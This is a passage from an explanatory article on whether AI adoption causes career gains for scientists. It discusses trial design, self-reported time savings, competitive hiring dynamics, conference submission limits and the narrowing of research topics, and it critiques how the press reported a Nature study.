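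The trial would also need about 1,500 scientists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in the share who ever lead a project, like the one in the Nature study. Randomising by laboratory would raise that number, because members of the same laboratory tend to have similar outcomes.

The biggest obstacle to a trial today is that the control group can use AI too, as in the language-model studies. If 90% of the scientists with special access and 60% of the controls used AI, a five-point effect would shrink to 1.5 points. The trial would then need about eleven times as many people, or roughly 17,000 in each group, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

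Banning AI for the control group might not work either. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) estimated that ChatGPT use in preprints was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI restricted access, such as China and Russia, than elsewhere. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, Italian software developers' output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. The use of tools to bypass internet restrictions also rose.

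Scientists who agreed to work without AI for years would also be unusual, and selection has already affected much shorter studies. In 2026, researchers tried to update the trial in which AI slowed developers down, but *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* reports that selection effects and problems measuring work done with AI agents prevented a reliable estimate.

A more practical trial would let everyone use ordinary chatbots and randomly assign scarcer resources, such as computing time, specialised models or a data scientist who helps laboratories use them. It would measure the benefit of adding better AI support to what scientists already have, so it couldn't show how their careers would have gone without AI.

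## What a career advantage means when most scientists use AI

The career gaps in the Nature study come from a period when few papers used AI. Hao and colleagues flagged only 0.75% of papers as using AI, so adopters mostly competed with people who worked without it. A scientist choosing tools in late 2026 competes with many more AI users. Nearly half of the 637 American and British scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed use AI every day, and most biomedical papers now seem to contain AI-assisted text, though the Nature study would have missed most of this help with writing.

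Even if AI caused the entire measured gap between adopters and non-adopters, that gap wouldn't show how much a scientist gains from using AI when most rivals already use it.

### What scientists report gaining

The scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week and reinvests all seven, this amounts to about 16% more work:

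(45 + 7) ÷ 45 = 1.16

Liao and colleagues found what looks like a much larger gain in their study of 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT. The 251 scientists they surveyed estimated that they work about 1.9 times as efficiently with AI as without it, at the same quality, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). Respondents thought that research coding would take nearly three times as long without AI, and developing ideas twice as long, according to 许's *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026).

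The two surveys are compatible if AI helps with only part of the week. A task that takes one hour with AI would take 1.9 hours without it, which saves 0.9 hours. To save seven hours, a scientist would need to spend about eight hours a week on such tasks:

7 ÷ 0.9 = 7.8

The same person could then truthfully report working almost twice as fast and saving seven hours a week.

The hours scientists save with AI don't automatically become papers. About 41% of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. If a chemist's spectrometer is already running day and night, seven more hours at a desk will produce more ideas to test but few extra results. Checking AI's answers also takes time, and about 45% of Liao and colleagues' respondents said that having to check or correct them limits AI's value.

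All these gains are also scientists' estimates, which require them to imagine the same week without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quotes, doubts that people can do this well and thinks AI enthusiasts are especially bad at it. Liao and colleagues' participants had signed up for a free ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. Only 14% of the participants answered the survey.

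To protect privacy, Liao and colleagues sorted the messages with automated tools and read none of them, so they couldn't check the labels by hand. Researchers also can't tell from a log of scientists' requests how much the scientists would have finished without the answers.

The companies that sell these tools also produce much of the evidence about them. Three people who work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor, wrote the ChatGPT study, and most members of Codreanu's team work at Google or Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzes 207,000 research sessions with the company's own model. The figures may still be right, and outsiders don't have the logs, but independent surveys would be a useful check.

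The Max Planck Society (2025) reported on one such survey, conducted in 2024. It was open to all employees of the society and of the Fraunhofer Society, another German research organisation, so it avoided the problem of recruiting AI enthusiasts through an AI product. The 6,215 researchers who completed it were broadly representative of the two organisations, but a better sample doesn't make people's estimates of their own productivity more accurate.

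### Doing more, and doing more than rivals

A scientist who saves seven hours a week gets more done than before, which is an absolute gain no matter what other scientists do. But when scientists compete for a fixed number of posts, only a relative gain, getting more done than their rivals, helps them.

Suppose five candidates apply for two posts, the hiring committee ranks them only by number of papers, and AI doubles the output of anyone who uses it.

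| Candidate | Nobody uses AI | Only C uses AI | Everyone uses AI | Everyone except B uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Who gets the posts | A and B | A and C | A and B | A and C |

If only C uses AI, C takes B's post. If all five use it, they write twice as many papers, but their ranking is the same as when nobody used it. B still has to use AI to avoid losing the post to C. Candidates can therefore need AI to keep their place even when it improves nobody's chances overall.

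The number of jobs isn't strictly fixed, but it doesn't rise just because applicants publish more. In *Fall Jobs Post 2026*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) expect most hiring in theoretical computer science to come from universities with healthy finances, while many others cut back or stop hiring.

The ranking stays the same only because AI helps all five candidates equally. If it helps some more than others, those candidates can move up permanently. For example, writing tools may help scientists who struggle with English move up by removing a disadvantage that had little to do with their research.

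The number of scientists who use AI determines whether a gap works mainly as a reward for using it or as a penalty for not using it. Suppose adopters always receive 24% more citations than similar non-adopters, as in the Nature study's matched comparison. The table shows how far each group's citations would be from the average for all these scientists.

| Share who use AI | Adopters | Non-adopters |
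|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% above average | 0.2% below |
| 50% | 11% above | 11% below |
| 90% | 2% above | 18% below |

When AI is rare, adopters stand out and everyone else is close to average, but when 90% of scientists use it, adopters are nearly average and the few non-adopters are well behind. A scientist deciding whether to adopt AI faces the same 24% difference in every row, so the pressure to use it may not fade as it spreads.

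The gap probably won't stay at 24%. Evans told Brown that if everybody uses AI in the same way, "everyone's going to compete over smaller and smaller performance advantages". Early adopters would then lose some of their advantage.

### Limits on submissions and publication lists

Paper counts also lose value when committees stop trusting them. Computer scientists have reacted first, perhaps because AI can help with almost every step of a theory paper, which needs no patients or laboratory. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

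STOC's organisers worry that people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems, or even solve them, without understanding the problems or why they matter. For 2027 they allow each author at most five submissions, publish every submitted paper and no longer hide authors' names from reviewers. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. They must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work, according to the call for papers.

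Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) warn in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* that the limit of five could hurt students whose advisers are on many papers, and that judging work by its video could hurt people who aren't native speakers of English. Non-native speakers may be among those who gain most from AI's help with writing, so judging by video could offset part of that gain.

Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. The conference allows up to 20 submissions per author, but only one from someone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. A newcomer who uses AI to write four papers instead of two can still submit only one of them there, while an established author who does the same can submit all four.

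A group of theory faculty also wants to change hiring. In a statement that Fortnow (2026) supports in *How Will We Judge?*, they ask departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for instance in a blackboard talk. Fortnow points out that counting papers was a problem long before AI, and asks whether departments will now reward good prompting and access to more expensive models.

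The proposal's date favours people with longer careers. Someone who wrote ten papers before July 2026 can present all ten plus three new ones, while a student who starts publishing in 2027 can present only three.

In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts describes a similar approach already common in Europe. Applicants for many jobs choose three papers to attach, and research funders in Germany and the Netherlands also judge track records by a small selection. Huiberts argues that this removes the reward for publishing many hasty papers, because a new paper helps only if it is better than the applicant's third-best.

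A three-paper limit doesn't make volume worthless, though. Suppose the quality of each paper is pure luck, so that it's equally likely to fall anywhere in the field's ranking. The average position of an author's best three out of *n* papers is then:

1 − 2 ÷ (*n* + 1)

The best three of ten papers average around the 82nd percentile, and the best three of twenty average around the 90th. Doubling output still helps, but much less than it would if the committee counted papers. If the author doubles output by halving the time spent on each paper, the best three could easily get worse.

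More submissions don't necessarily mean more publications, either. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), an editorial in the management journal *Organization Science*, examines AI and incentives in peer review. *More Versus Better, Part III*, also from the journal, reports that its submissions have risen by 42% since ChatGPT's release, mainly because of lower-quality AI-generated text. Editors reject most AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, so higher output has mostly brought those authors more rejections, at least at this journal.

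More than 30% of the journal's reviews also show some AI involvement. In an interview in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026), the editor-in-chief said that journals should redesign from scratch how they evaluate research, instead of adjusting the current system.

### Rewards that may narrow science

The other main result of Hao and colleagues' Nature study is that, across science as a whole, AI papers cover a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, and the papers citing them engage with one another 22% less. According to the University of Chicago summary, the narrowing appears in the vast majority of more than 200 subfields.

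The 4.63% figure compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. When fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, the others can still cover the remaining topics. The effect could become much larger if most papers used AI and had the same tendency. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) notes that the narrowing and lower engagement don't have to be bad, and a field might well benefit from concentrating on a problem it can finally solve.

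Hao and colleagues connect the two results through incentives. Scientists adopt AI because it brings personal rewards, and they move towards topics that already have a lot of data because AI works best there. Each scientist makes a sensible choice, but together they leave other questions unexplored. Evans told Brown that individual scientists "have to deal with survival", meaning they have to win the next grant and get promoted. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues also reported a shift towards safer questions, which fits the argument but doesn't show that career rewards caused the shift.

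The argument requires scientists to expect a reward, but the reward doesn't have to be real. A doctoral student who believes that AI triples output may drop a question with little data for one with a large public dataset, even if AI adds nothing to her output. Scientists could form this belief without reading the Nature study, because for decades they could see that colleagues who used AI published a lot. They could mistake selection for an effect of AI as easily as a reader of the headline figures can.

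The way to stop the narrowing of research topics depends on whether the career rewards driving it are real or greatly overestimated. If they are real, scientists have good reason to keep following them, and funders would have to change what they pay for. Evans suggests funding data collection and research that AI can't yet easily improve. If scientists greatly overestimate the rewards, better evidence could weaken the incentive by itself, and disappointed adopters might return to other topics.

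Hao and colleagues measured careers and topics but not motives, so they can't tell these cases apart. AI papers might also cluster where data are plentiful for reasons that have little to do with career rewards. A biologist with a million cell images, for example, may use a neural network because nobody can sort that many by hand. In that case, changing how universities hire would do little to reduce the clustering.

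### How Evans and the press described the figures

If belief can drive adoption, the way the figures are described to scientists matters. Some descriptions presented an association as an effect. The University of Chicago summary, published by Evans's centre, calls AI "a career accelerator" for individual scientists. Brown wrote that AI "significantly boosted the careers of some scientists", and reported Evans's view that using it had been a clear strategic advantage.

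Zhao was closer to the data when writing that adopters "have published three times more papers", which compares groups. But the article opens with the saying "AI won't replace you, but someone using AI might" and suggests that the study shows a divide between "winners and laggards". That claim is about relative advantage, and it encourages readers to adopt AI for fear of falling behind.

Marginal Revolution quoted the figures from the study's abstract and warned readers to treat them as "quite context-specific numbers". Neither that post nor the pieces by AAP, Brown and the University of Chicago mention the much smaller gaps in the matched comparison.
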